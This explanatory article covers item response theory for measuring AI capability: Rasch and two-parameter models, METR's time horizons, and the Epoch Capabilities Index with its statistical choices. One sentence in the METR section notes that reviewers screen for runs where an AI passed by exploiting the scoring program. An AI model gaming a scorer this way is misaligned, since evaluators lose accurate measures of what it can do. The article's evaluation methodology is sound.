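# Item response theory in AI capability measurement and forecasting

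## Estimating ability and difficulty from a table of results

Item response theory is a family of statistical models that use test results to estimate the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each item on the same scale. The results form a table with one row per test-taker, one column per item, and an entry wherever a test-taker attempted an item. Psychometricians, the statisticians of mental testing, developed the theory for examinations, and tests such as the SAT and the GRE rely on it. Over the past decade, researchers have also applied it to AI systems. Two widely cited measures of AI progress use it or closely related models. The time horizons published by the evaluation group METR express ability in hours of human work. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, puts many benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) on one scale.

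The usual test score is the share of items a test-taker got right. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021) note in their review, *Item Response Theory*, that total scores work when everyone answers the same items but can become unusable when people receive different ones. If one AI scores 90% on school arithmetic and another scores 40% on research mathematics, the percentages alone do not show which is better at mathematics. This problem is common in AI testing because evaluators rarely run every AI on every benchmark.

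Average scores also stop distinguishing between AIs when a benchmark is much too hard or too easy for them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the Epoch index, points out that the first GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was far more capable. Similarly, o1 and o3 would probably both score near the top on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. Each benchmark separates AIs only over a limited range of ability, so measuring progress over a long period takes several benchmarks.

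### The Rasch model and the two-parameter model

The simplest model in the family, the Rasch model, gives each AI one ability and each item one difficulty. The probability that the AI succeeds on the item is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

The AI's chance of success depends only on the gap between its ability and the task's difficulty. When the two are equal, the chance is 50%. It rises to 73% when ability exceeds difficulty by 1, 88% when it does so by 2, and 95% by 3. When difficulty exceeds ability by the same amounts, the chances are 27%, 12% and 5%. The gap equals the log-odds of success, the natural logarithm of P/(1 − P), where P is the chance of success, so one can calculate it from a success rate. For example, a rate of 88% means odds of about 7.4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 7.4 is about 2.

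The two-parameter logistic model (2PL) adds a slope for each item, which psychometricians call its discrimination:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

An item with a steep curve separates AIs well if their abilities are close to its difficulty, but hardly separates AIs that are all far above it or all far below it. On an item with a shallow curve, the probability of success rises gradually over a wide range of ability. Some analysts add a third parameter for guessing, since a random guess among four options is right a quarter of the time.

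The idea is older than either formula. *Data Analysis Using Item Response Theory Methodology* (Thorpe and Favia, 2012) reproduces a 1925 chart by the psychologist L. L. Thurstone that shows, for questions from an early intelligence test, the share of children of each age who answered correctly. The age at which half the children answer a question correctly can serve as its difficulty. The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published his model in 1960, and Allan Birnbaum set out the two-parameter version in 1968.

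Researchers first applied item response theory to AI systems around 2016. Martínez-Plumed, Prudêncio and colleagues (2016), in *Making Sense of Item Response Theory in Machine Learning*, treated 128 classifiers (programs that sort examples into categories) as the test-takers and the examples as the items. They had earlier tried the idea on a single type of classifier. Lalor, Wu and Yu (2016), in *Building an Evaluation Scale using Item Response Theory*, applied it to language processing and reported that they were the first to do so. The US standards agency NIST has since published *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), which proposes related models that estimate item difficulty in AI benchmarks.

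### Linking AIs through a shared task

Suppose two AIs attempt two tasks many times each. AI A succeeds on 50% of its attempts at task 1 and 12% at task 2. AI B succeeds on 88% and 50%. In log-odds, A's results are about 0 and −2, and B's are about 2 and 0. B is therefore 2 units ahead on both tasks, and task 2 is 2 units harder for both AIs. The Rasch model requires the gap between any two AIs to be the same on every task, which may not hold in real data.

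If we set A's ability to 0, then task 1 has difficulty 0, because A has an even chance of solving it. Task 2 is 2 units harder, so its difficulty is 2. B has an even chance of solving task 2, so B's ability is also 2.

Suppose we run a new AI, C, on task 2 only. It succeeds 73% of the time, which is a log-odds of 1, so C's ability is one unit above the task's difficulty, at 3. We can also use the model to predict how C would do on task 1, which it has never attempted. C's ability is 3 units above that task's difficulty, so it should succeed about 95% of the time.

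| AI | Ability | Task 1 (difficulty 0) | Task 2 (difficulty 2) | Average of observed results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 50% | 12% | 31% |
| B | 2 | 88% | 50% | 69% |
| C | 3 | 95% (predicted) | 73% | 73% |

C's raw average is barely higher than B's because C attempted only the harder task. The ability estimates correct for this. The 95% is also a forecast that anyone can check by running C on task 1, and correct forecasts of this kind are the best evidence that a scale is sound.

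*AI Measurement Science*, a Stanford textbook by Truong and Koyejo (2025), shows algebraically why the comparison comes out the same on either task. Subtracting one AI's log-odds of success on an item from another's cancels the item's difficulty and leaves only the difference between the two abilities. Rasch called this property specific objectivity and made it a requirement for measurement.

The cancellation fails when tasks have different slopes. If task 2 has a slope of 2 and every ability and difficulty stays the same, C's gap of 1 counts double, and its predicted success rises from 73% to 88%. A's falls from 12% to about 2%, while B's stays at 50% because its ability equals the task's difficulty. B's lead over A is still 2 units of log-odds on task 1, but it is now 4 on task 2. Truong and Koyejo recount that psychometricians have argued for decades about how to handle items with different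 slopes. Rasch's followers discard them because they hold that such items do not measure the same thing, while most others keep them and estimate the slopes. Estimating the slopes is probably the only practical option for AI benchmarks, which nobody designed to have equal slopes, but it loses the guarantee that the log-odds difference between two AIs is the same on every item.

### Estimating everything at once

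The example could be solved by hand because its numbers were tidy. Real tables are noisy and have missing results, and both the abilities and the difficulties are unknown at the start. The standard method is maximum likelihood, which finds the abilities and difficulties that make the observed results most probable. Each attempt contributes P if the AI succeeded and 1 − P if it failed, and the likelihood is the product of these terms. Joint estimation varies all the abilities and difficulties together until the likelihood is as large as possible.

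In practice a computer does this by repeated correction. Suppose each AI in the example made 100 attempts at each task, leaving out C for now. The computer starts every ability and difficulty at zero, which gives a predicted success rate of 50%, or 100 successes out of 200 for each AI. A had only 62 successes, so the computer lowers its ability. B had 138, so the computer raises its ability. Task 1 produced 138 successes against a predicted 100, so the computer lowers its difficulty, and it raises the difficulty of task 2, which produced 62. It changes each number only a little, then recomputes the predictions and compares again. Truong and Koyejo show that the right correction to an ability is proportional to the sum of observed minus predicted results, so the process stops when the predicted total for every AI and every task matches the real one.

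An older method, due to Birnbaum, holds the abilities fixed while fitting the item parameters, then holds the item parameters fixed while fitting the abilities, and repeats. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues used it for their classifiers.

Empty cells add nothing to the likelihood product, so joint maximum likelihood can in principle be used on an incomplete table. *Joint Maximum Likelihood Estimation for High-dimensional Exploratory Item Response Analysis* (2017) extends its guarantees to such tables, but only on the assumption that results are missing completely at random. That assumption is violated when a developer publishes only favorable scores.

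Adding test-takers to a test of fixed length does not remove the bias in the estimated difficulties, because each new test-taker adds another unknown ability. Truong and Koyejo consider this bias small once a benchmark has more than about 100 items. For shorter benchmarks, they prefer methods that remove the individual abilities from the calculation, for instance by averaging over an assumed distribution of abilities.

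An AI that succeeds at every task has no finite ability estimate, because raising its estimated ability always raises the likelihood. Analysts can get a finite estimate by penalizing extreme values, but the result then depends heavily on the penalty. Once a test is saturated, analysts need a harder one, and item response theory can link the two if some AIs have taken both.

### Zero, unit and overlap

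The correction procedure above eventually settles at abilities of −1 for A and 1 for B, and difficulties of −1 for task 1 and 1 for task 2. The hand calculation gave 0, 2, 0 and 2. Both answers are right, because every prediction depends on the gap between an ability and a difficulty, and the gaps are the same. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty would also leave the predictions unchanged. The analyst therefore has to fix the zero point by convention, for example by setting the average ability, or the difficulty of one chosen item, to zero.

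The unit is arbitrary too. Ho and colleagues note that in the 2PL, one can double all the abilities and difficulties, halve all the slopes, and fit the data exactly as well. The Rasch model fixes the common slope at 1, which implicitly sets the unit to one unit of log-odds. An ability of 3 therefore means nothing by itself, but in the Rasch model it gives a 73% chance of success on an item of difficulty 2. Ratios of abilities are also meaningless. C at 3 is not "50% more capable" than B at 2, since with a different zero the same two AIs would be at 13 and 12.

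The same freedom explains why results that share no AIs or tasks cannot be put on one scale. If AIs D and E have attempted only tasks 3 and 4, and A, B and C have attempted neither, then adding 5 to the abilities of D and E and to the difficulties of tasks 3 and 4 again changes no predictions. We therefore cannot determine from the data whether D is better than A, and more testing within each group would not help. Running one AI on tasks from both groups would put them on the same scale.

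*Maximum likelihood estimation in the sparse Rasch model* (Peng, Qu and colleagues, 2025) treats the table as a network, with a line between each test-taker and each item they attempted. Estimation requires the whole network to be connected, but it can have very few lines. With about as many items as test-takers, the number of items each test-taker must attempt grows only with the logarithm of the number of test-takers. That result assumes that items are assigned at random. In AI testing, old systems tend to have results on old benchmarks and new systems on new ones, so a comparison across several years depends on a chain of intermediate systems and benchmarks. If the estimate for task 2 is half a unit too high, the estimate of C's ability is also half a unit too high, and so is every other estimate tied to the scale through C.

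### One ability, and nothing left over

The estimates depend mainly on two assumptions. The first is unidimensionality, which means that each AI's ability is a single number. Once that number is known, nothing else about the AI, such as its maker or its training, would improve a prediction of whether it will succeed on any item.

If one AI succeeds on 88% of attempts at a mathematics task and 50% at a coding task, and a second AI has the reverse record, the first must have higher ability to explain the mathematics results but lower ability to explain the coding results. No pair of abilities can fit both, even if each task has its own positive slope. A Rasch fit estimates equal ability for the two AIs and predicts 69% in all four cells, an error of 19 points in each.

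Milder cases are common. Ho and colleagues, who say that one number cannot really capture an AI's capabilities, found that Anthropic's Claude systems did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse than predicted on one that involves images. Even a narrow skill can draw on several abilities. Lalor and colleagues had nearly 1,000 people judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and found that the three kinds of sentence pair required three separate abilities. Multidimensional models, which give each AI several ability scores, can handle this, but they lose the single ranking that made the method attractive.

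The second assumption is local independence. Chen and colleagues define it as conditional independence of the responses given the ability. In other words, for an AI of known ability, the probability of any pattern of results is the product of the probabilities for the separate items:

P(result 1, result 2, … | ability) = P(result 1 | ability) × P(result 2 | ability) × …

Results on different items are strongly related across AIs, because able AIs succeed on most items. Local independence is the assumption that ability accounts for this entire relation. *AI Cartography* (2026) states that the assumption fails for a pair of items if they still covary after one subtracts what ability explains.

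Two tasks that need the same trick violate local independence. An AI whose ability matches the difficulty of both tasks has an even chance of passing either one. Under local independence, a quarter of such AIs would pass both, a quarter would fail both, and half would pass exactly one. But if passing depends only on knowing the trick, half pass both and half fail both. The second task then adds no information, but the likelihood still includes it as independent evidence. In a test made up entirely of such pairs, the stated margins of error would be too narrow by a factor of about 1.4.

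*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) reports how strongly pairs of benchmark items remain correlated after subtracting the IRT model's predictions. The average correlation was close to zero. About 1% of pairs exceeded a common warning threshold on two multiple-choice benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, probably because of shared templates or topics. On the arithmetic benchmark GSM8K, 0.2% did. These results are reassuring, but 1,000 items form about half a million pairs, so 1% is still about 5,000 pairs.

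By contrast, Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI systems systematically violate such assumptions, because their errors shift with phrasing, formatting and sampling settings in ways that human errors do not. The two findings can both be true. If an awkward prompt format lowers one AI's results on all items, its estimated ability drops, but no pair of items looks suspicious.

### Ability is not accuracy

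Jo and Wilson also make the more basic objection that ability, unlike accuracy, can't be counted directly from the results. It is a parameter of whichever statistical model the evaluator chose, and a different model can give a different estimate of ability from the same results.

For example, two items might both have difficulty 0, with slopes 1 and 2. If one AI solves only the steeper item and another solves only the shallower one, both have an accuracy of 50%. The Rasch model uses only the number of items solved, so it gives both AIs an ability of 0. The 2PL weights each success by the item's slope, so it gives the first AI an ability of about 0.42 and the second about −0.42.

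Accuracy and ability can differ widely on real data. Lalor and colleagues tested a neural network on their sentence pairs and estimated its ability on scales built from the human answers. On one easy set it was right 96.5% of the time, which put it slightly below the average person. On a harder set it was right only 78.9% of the time but ranked above 96% of people. Accuracy is useful for predicting how often the system will be right on similar questions, and ability for comparing it with other test-takers.

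An AI's estimated ability can also depend on which other AIs and benchmarks are in the table. Truong and Koyejo note that if the Rasch model fits, the estimate should be the same, within sampling error, whichever calibrated items the AI attempts. But the fit is imperfect for AI systems, so adding a benchmark to the table can change an AI's estimated ability even though nobody has run that AI again. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) object to this dependence in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, and point to methods that rate the demands of each task from a written rubric instead.

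## Measuring ability in hours of human work: METR's time horizons

METR makes ability easier to interpret by expressing a task's difficulty as human time, the time a skilled person takes to complete it. An AI's 50% time horizon is the human time at which a fitted curve gives the AI a 50% chance of success. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure, and METR has since published horizons for many of the leading public AIs.

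### From timed tasks to a horizon

Most of the published horizons come from a suite called Time Horizon 1.1. It has 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks take people from about a second to more than 20 hours. Each task comes with written instructions and a program that scores the result as a success or a failure.

METR first hires professionals and times them doing the tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, they have about five years of relevant experience on average and generally get the same instructions as the AIs. The human time of a task is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours. The Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) note in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*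 that 29% of the tasks have no usable timings, so an expert's estimate is used instead. Because the professionals are new to the tasks, METR compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who already knew the project might finish much sooner.

Next, METR runs each AI on each task several times, usually six to eight. Reviewers check for runs in which the AI got a passing score by exploiting the scoring program. METR does not use the AI's own time in the calculation, which is typically several times shorter than the human time. A two-hour horizon therefore describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the AI can work unattended.

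The last step fits a logistic curve to each AI's results:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (log₂ horizon − log₂ human time)))

METR estimates the horizon and the slope by maximum likelihood, giving less weight to tasks from large families of similar tasks. A task in a family of 16 has a quarter of the weight of a task that stands alone.

Suppose an AI has a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 0.6, which means that its log-odds of success fall by 0.6 each time human time doubles. The curve then gives these predictions:

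| Human time | 4 min | 12 min | 30 min | 60 min | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted success | 91% | 80% | 65% | 50% | 35% | 23% | 14% |

To find the 80% horizon directly, note that an 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, or a log-odds of about 1.39. At 0.6 per doubling, the task has to be 1.39 / 0.6 = 2.3 doublings shorter than 60 minutes, which is about 12 minutes. In general,

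80% horizon = 50% horizon × 2^(−1.39 / slope)

The value of the slope depends on the base of the logarithm, which differs between publications, so anyone who reuses a published slope needs to check the base. Nguyen and Fithian write METR's formula with base-2 logarithms, as above. Barry (2026), in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, uses natural logarithms and gives the 80% horizon as the 50% horizon times (1/4)^(1/slope). The example curve has a slope of 0.6 in base 2 and 0.87 in natural logarithms. Putting 0.6 into Barry's formula would give an 80% horizon of 6 minutes instead of the correct 12.

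### How the method departs from the two-parameter model

METR's formula looks like the 2PL, with the logarithm of the horizon as the ability and the logarithm of human time as the difficulty. But an ordinary 2PL estimates the difficulties from the AIs' own results, whereas METR sets them before any AI has attempted a task, so it can fit each AI separately. This removes two of the problems with ability scales, because the zero and the unit are no longer arbitrary and adding a new AI can't change the horizon of an old one.

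METR has to assume tasks that take humans the same time are equally hard for every AI. It assigns the same difficulty to a 30-minute task that needs one obscure fact and a 30-minute task that needs careful debugging.

The slope here is also a parameter of the AI, rather than of the item as in the 2PL. The ranking of two AIs can therefore depend on the chosen success rate. If a second AI has a 50% horizon of 45 minutes and a slope of 1, its 80% horizon is about 17 minutes. Its 50% horizon is shorter than that of the AI in the example, but its 80% horizon is longer.

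### How much the choices of analysis matter

Barry examined these choices after METR found a mistake in its own fits. Until 3 March 2026, METR's software subtracted a penalty for steep slopes from the likelihood, which made every curve a little too shallow. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent AIs by up to 20%.

A shallow curve inflates the horizon of a strong AI because there are so few long tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon when Barry wrote, came out at about 12 hours, and no task in the suite is longer than 30 hours. The point where its curve crosses 50% thus depends heavily on the slope, and the slope depends partly on very easy tasks, which AIs occasionally fail. If the curve gives an AI a 99.9% chance of success and it fails, that one result multiplies the likelihood by 0.001, so the fit flattens the whole curve to make such failures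 more probable. When Barry changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record was now strictly better.

*Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* points out that there is no strong theoretical reason for the curve to be logistic. Barry tried eleven alternatives, including curves that allow for a small failure rate on trivial tasks and smoothing methods that assume no formula. For Opus 4.6, the reasonable ones differed by a factor of about 1.5 in the 50% horizon and 2 in the 80% horizon. Of the curves he compared, a logistic with one slope shared by all AIs best predicted an AI's results on task families left out of the fit.

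If all AIs share one slope, METR's method becomes a Rasch model with the difficulties fixed in advance. The 80% horizon is then the same fraction of the 50% horizon for every AI, and the AIs rank in the same order at every success rate. Barry's result suggests that separate slopes add more noise than information, so conclusions based on one AI's unusually long or short 80% horizon call for caution. With a shared slope, Opus 4.6's estimated horizon is a little over 8 hours.

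The choice of tasks can matter even more. About 15% of the suite is public, and an AI might have seen those tasks in training. Leaving them out changes most 50% horizons by 5–10%, but it cuts Opus 4.6's by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop comes from the five public tasks of RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research problems. Opus 4.6 scored far higher than its predecessor on four of them, including one where the score rose from 0% to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and Barry thinks the scores are legitimate because Opus 4.6 also does well on this kind of optimisation problem elsewhere. If so, the 12-hour estimate is as valid as the 7-hour one.

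Human times are also noisy. Barry estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of 4. The times for the longest tasks are probably too high, because overestimated tasks are more likely to rank among the longest. That would inflate the horizons of the strongest AIs. To estimate by how much, Barry added more noise to the human times, recorded how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This lowered the estimated horizon of Opus 4.6 by about a third, to 7 hours 38 minutes, but he could not rule out anything from no reduction to 60%. ErnestScribbler's later *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) also found that individual horizons are sensitive to errors in human times.

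Barry nevertheless considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve. METR computes its confidence intervals by resampling the task families, tasks and attempts and refitting each time, so the intervals reflect chance in which tasks are in the suite. They often extend a factor of 2 in each direction. METR's Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Combining the shared slope with the private tasks brings the estimate to just under 6 hours, which is still inside that interval. But the intervals do not account for bias in the human times, or for the chance that the whole suite is unlike the work a reader cares about.

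### Repeated runs and local independence

METR's standard fit treats every run as independent once the AI's horizon and the human time of the task are known, but runs on the same task tend to have the same outcome. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, so its predicted success rate on tasks that take humans 90 minutes to 3 hours is close to 50%. If runs were independent, six runs would all succeed or all fail on only about 3% of such tasks. METR reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them and always failed on another third.

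Nguyen and Fithian made the same comparison across all 228 tasks and 26 AIs. Of the sets of repeated runs, 83% were unanimous, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent. The expected share is well above 3% because most tasks are much too easy or much too hard for a given AI.

Some of the excess probably arises because human time is an imperfect measure of difficulty. If one two-hour task is easy for all AIs and another is hard for all of them, runs will agree within each task even if they are independent given the task's true difficulty. Some may also be specific to an AI and a task, as when one AI knows a trick that the task needs. We can't separate these two sources using the 83% figure alone, so it is strong evidence against independence given human time but weaker evidence against local independence in the usual sense.

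Eight runs on one task provide far less information than one run on each of eight tasks. METR accounts for this in its confidence intervals by resampling whole task families and tasks.

### Does human time measure difficulty?

To find out how human time relates to difficulty, one has to estimate the difficulty of each task from the AIs' results. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, had already fitted an item response model to METR's data, mainly to compare possible trends. Nguyen and Fithian use a Rasch-type model and split the difficulty of each task into three parts:

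difficulty = f(log₂ human time) + family effect + task effect

Here f is a smooth curve that never falls as human time rises. METR's method assumes it is a straight line. The family effect allows a group of similar tasks to be harder or easier than expected from their human times, and the task effect does the same for a single task. The model also allows the results of repeated runs of one AI on one task to be more alike than ability and difficulty would predict.

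The fitted f is close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. On average, a 30-minute task in the suite is hardly more difficult for an AI than a 2-minute one. A small gain in ability can therefore raise an AI's horizon from 4 minutes to 15. Nguyen and Fithian conclude that raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although METR's chart shows both as the same tenfold jump.

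Their model predicted results on held-out task families better than the shared-slope logistic curve on all twelve measures they tried. Most of the gain came from AIs of the GPT-4 era, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and for most individual AIs the gain was too small to distinguish from chance. The old and new curves nearly coincide for the strongest AIs, so the flat stretch changes how one should read the early part of METR's chart but has little effect on the latest horizons.

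Nguyen and Fithian also rescaled their model's ability estimates, without converting them to human time, to fit METR's published horizons on a logarithmic scale. The fit was almost perfect, with an R² of 0.996 (1 would mean that the abilities account for all the variation in METR's numbers). A high R² is easy to reach when horizons range from minutes to many hours, so the stronger evidence is that the abilities match METR's numbers visibly better than the same model's time horizons do. This is probably because an ability estimate draws on an AI's results on every task, so a flat stretch in f hardly affects it, while a time horizon depends on the shape of f at a single point. METR's numbers are therefore sound as a ranking and as a measure of the gaps between AIs, even where their conversion into minutes is inaccurate.

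*BRIDGE* (2026) also estimates human time from difficulty. It fits a 2PL to AIs' successes and failures on several benchmarks without using human times, then calibrates the difficulties against tasks whose human times are known. Difficulty closely tracks the logarithm of human time, in a roughly straight line. This is compatible with Nguyen and Fithian's curve, which is also close to straight apart from the one stretch. *BRIDGE* is useful because it can assign human times to the tasks of a new benchmark that nobody has timed, using only the AIs' results. The accuracy of those times depends on the calibration and on whether human time relates to difficulty in the new benchmark as it did in the old ones.

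Human time does not predict AI success well in every domain. When METR's Thomas Kwa and Vincent Cheng applied the method to video understanding in 2025, they found only a low correlation between the two, and Nguyen and Fithian cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues that found a similar result across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. Where human time predicts little, the fitted slope is close to zero and horizons become very unstable. Suppose an AI improves enough to raise its success rate on tasks at its old horizon from 50% to 62%, a gain of 0.5 in log-odds. If the slope is 0.6 log-odds per doubling of human time, its horizon grows by a factor of about 1.8. If the slope is 0.1, the same improvement multiplies the horizon by 32. An ordinary ability score could still work well in such a domain, but expressing it in hours would be misleading.

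### The November 2026 update

By the spring of 2026 the suite was too easy to measure the strongest AIs well. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. On 20 November it published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), with an updated suite that adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the report's main results, citing the news site The Information. Recent AIs, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the time horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, or increasing about tenfold per year.

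A horizon of a week is much longer than the longest task in the old suite, so the new number depends on the added tasks and on how well METR knows their human times. Cotra observed that the times for long tasks in the old suite were more often guessed than measured. If the human times for the longest tasks were all too high by a factor of 4, the latest horizons could be too long by up to two doublings, or about seven months of progress at the reported pace.

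The update also includes tasks that no program can score. METR asked AIs to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). AIs also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An AI that can complete a week-long programming task may therefore fail at much shorter tasks that call for judgment.

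## Putting many benchmarks on one scale: the Epoch Capabilities Index

METR sets the difficulty of each task in advance by timing people. For the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI instead estimates the difficulty of each benchmark from the AIs' own scores, at the same time as it estimates their abilities. The formula has the same shape as the 2PL:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

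The item is a whole benchmark, and each entry in the table is a percentage score. An AI whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The fit doesn't use results on single questions, so two AIs that solve opposite halves of a benchmark are treated as having the same result. Ho and colleagues, whose paper introduced the method, used average scores because those are the only results published for many benchmarks. They acknowledge that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight without adding any data.

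A benchmark's slope depends on how much its questions vary in difficulty. If all of them are about equally hard, AIs go from failing most of them to solving most of them within a short range of ability. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4, WeirdML (unusual machine learning problems) and ARC-AGI (abstract puzzles):

| Ability | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
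|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

Benchmarks with steeper slopes also count more towards the ability estimate. Suppose an AI scores 59% on WeirdML, which alone would put its ability at 150, and 48% on ARC-AGI, which alone would put it at 145. The ability that minimises the squared errors is about 145.6, much closer to the ARC-AGI figure. This weighting makes sense because five percentage points of noise correspond to 2.5 points of ability on WeirdML but only 1 on ARC-AGI. But it also means that an AI gains more from doing unusually well on steep benchmarks than on shallow ones.

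### Which scores go in

In September 2026 the index covered 264 AIs and 59 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. Epoch runs 13 of the benchmarks itself and takes scores for 32 from outside leaderboards. For the other 14, mostly older tests such as GSM8K and WinoGrande, it uses scores that developers report.

Epoch first rescales the scores so that random guessing counts as 0% and the best achievable score counts as 100%. On a test with four options per question, a raw 40% becomes 20%. In the original version of FrontierMath, 43% of the problems in Tiers 1–3 had errors, so a raw 40% there becomes about 70%. If an AI has results at several settings, such as different amounts of thinking, Epoch takes the highest score on each benchmark. The index therefore reflects an AI's best performance, which may be better than what a typical user gets.

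Epoch gives an AI an ECI only if it has scores on at least four benchmarks, and leaves out AIs from before 2023 because they have too few results. Even so, most pairs of AI and benchmark have no score. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 AIs and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairs.

### From raw abilities to 130 and 150

The zero and unit of the scale are arbitrary, as in any 2PL model. Ho and colleagues fixed them by setting WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. This gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet an ability of 1.81 and GPT-5 an ability of 2.65. For the published index, Epoch stretches and shifts the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150, which makes one raw unit about 24 points. The original GPT-4's ability of 1.60 converts to 125. Epoch gave it 125.7 in the 2025 version of the index, which used slightly different data.

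Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes the scale as linear, so that a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on it. Because the index uses a logistic curve, 10 points always add the same amount to the log-odds of a given benchmark score (0.8 on WeirdML and 2.1 on ARC-AGI). The essay *General capability* objects that questions about the speed of progress need a scale that is linear in capability itself, while a benchmark scale may only put AIs in roughly the right order. Epoch partly agrees, warning that other things people care about need not be linear in ECI.

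### Why old scores change

Epoch refits all abilities, difficulties and slopes whenever new results arrive, so old scores can shift. Scores also shift when the estimates for the two reference AIs change. If new results reduced GPT-5's lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 5% on the raw scale, Epoch would have to stretch the scale to keep them 20 points apart. An AI at 160 would then move to about 161.6, even if its own raw ability had not changed.

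Some changes have been larger. The table compares values from the 2025 version with those Epoch AI used on 1 September 2026. Where the earlier version listed several settings of an AI, the table shows the highest value.

| AI | ECI in 2025 | ECI on 1 September 2026 | 90% interval in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 112.0 | 111.8 | 103.8–115.7 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 125.7 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
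| Kimi K2 (July 2025) | 134.9 | 140.6 | 137.4–142.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 142.5 | 146.9 | 145.2–148.3 |
| Grok 4 | 145.9 | 146.9 | 145.3–148.5 |

The older AIs' ECI scores hardly changed, but those of Kimi K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which were new when Epoch compiled the first set of values, rose by 5.7 and 4.4 points. Part of the rise may come from Epoch taking the best score across settings, which it did not do in the 2025 version. Both early values lie outside the later 90% intervals, so an ECI published soon after an AI's release can be less certain than its interval suggests.

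The highest scores on the index on 1 September 2026 were 162.5 for Claude Fable 5, 161.7 for GPT-5.5 Pro, 161.6 for Claude Opus 5 and 161.1 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The interval for Claude Fable 5 ran from 159.3 to 165.8, so the order of these four is uncertain. The list does not include GPT-6 Astra. The scores come from the method that Epoch replaced in November.

### From least squares to a Bayesian model

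Ho and colleagues fitted the formula by least squares, choosing the abilities, difficulties and slopes that minimize the sum of the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, plus a small penalty on extreme values. To estimate the uncertainty of an ability, they changed it until the total error had risen by 5%. Epoch's index at first used the same kind of fit, but got its 90% intervals by bootstrapping, or refitting the formula to many resampled versions of the data.

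Least squares gives an error of five percentage points the same weight at any score and on any benchmark, even though scores vary less near the ends of the range and some benchmarks are noisier than others. On 4 November 2026 Epoch published *Updating the Epoch Capabilities Index methodology to use a Bayesian model*, by Emilia Álvarez and Alexander Barry, who cite better-justified uncertainty estimates and direct comparisons between AIs as the reasons for the change.

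The formula for the expected score is the same as before. The new part is an explicit assumption about how actual scores scatter around it. Epoch uses a beta distribution, which only produces values between 0 and 1, with a standard deviation of

2 × noise × √(expected score × (1 − expected score))

Epoch estimates a separate noise level for each benchmark from the data. If the noise level is 0.1, the standard deviation of the score is 10 percentage points at an expected score of 50%, 6 points at 90% and 2 points at 99%. An unexpected miss near the ceiling therefore counts for more than it did under least squares.

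A Bayesian fit also needs priors, which describe what the analyst considers plausible before seeing the scores. Epoch's priors for ability and difficulty are wide and flat. For slopes and noise levels, Epoch assumes that benchmarks resemble one another and estimates how closely from the data. The index still doesn't use an AI's maker, release date or training compute.

The computer then draws thousands of sets of abilities, difficulties, slopes and noise levels, with the probability of drawing each set proportional to its plausibility given the scores and the priors. An AI's ECI is its average ability across the draws, and its 90% credible interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. To compare two AIs, one can count the draws in which the first has higher ability, which is more informative than checking whether their intervals overlap. Epoch rescales every draw to put Claude 3.5 Sonnet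 at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Those two scores therefore have no uncertainty, and the interval for any other AI describes its position relative to them.

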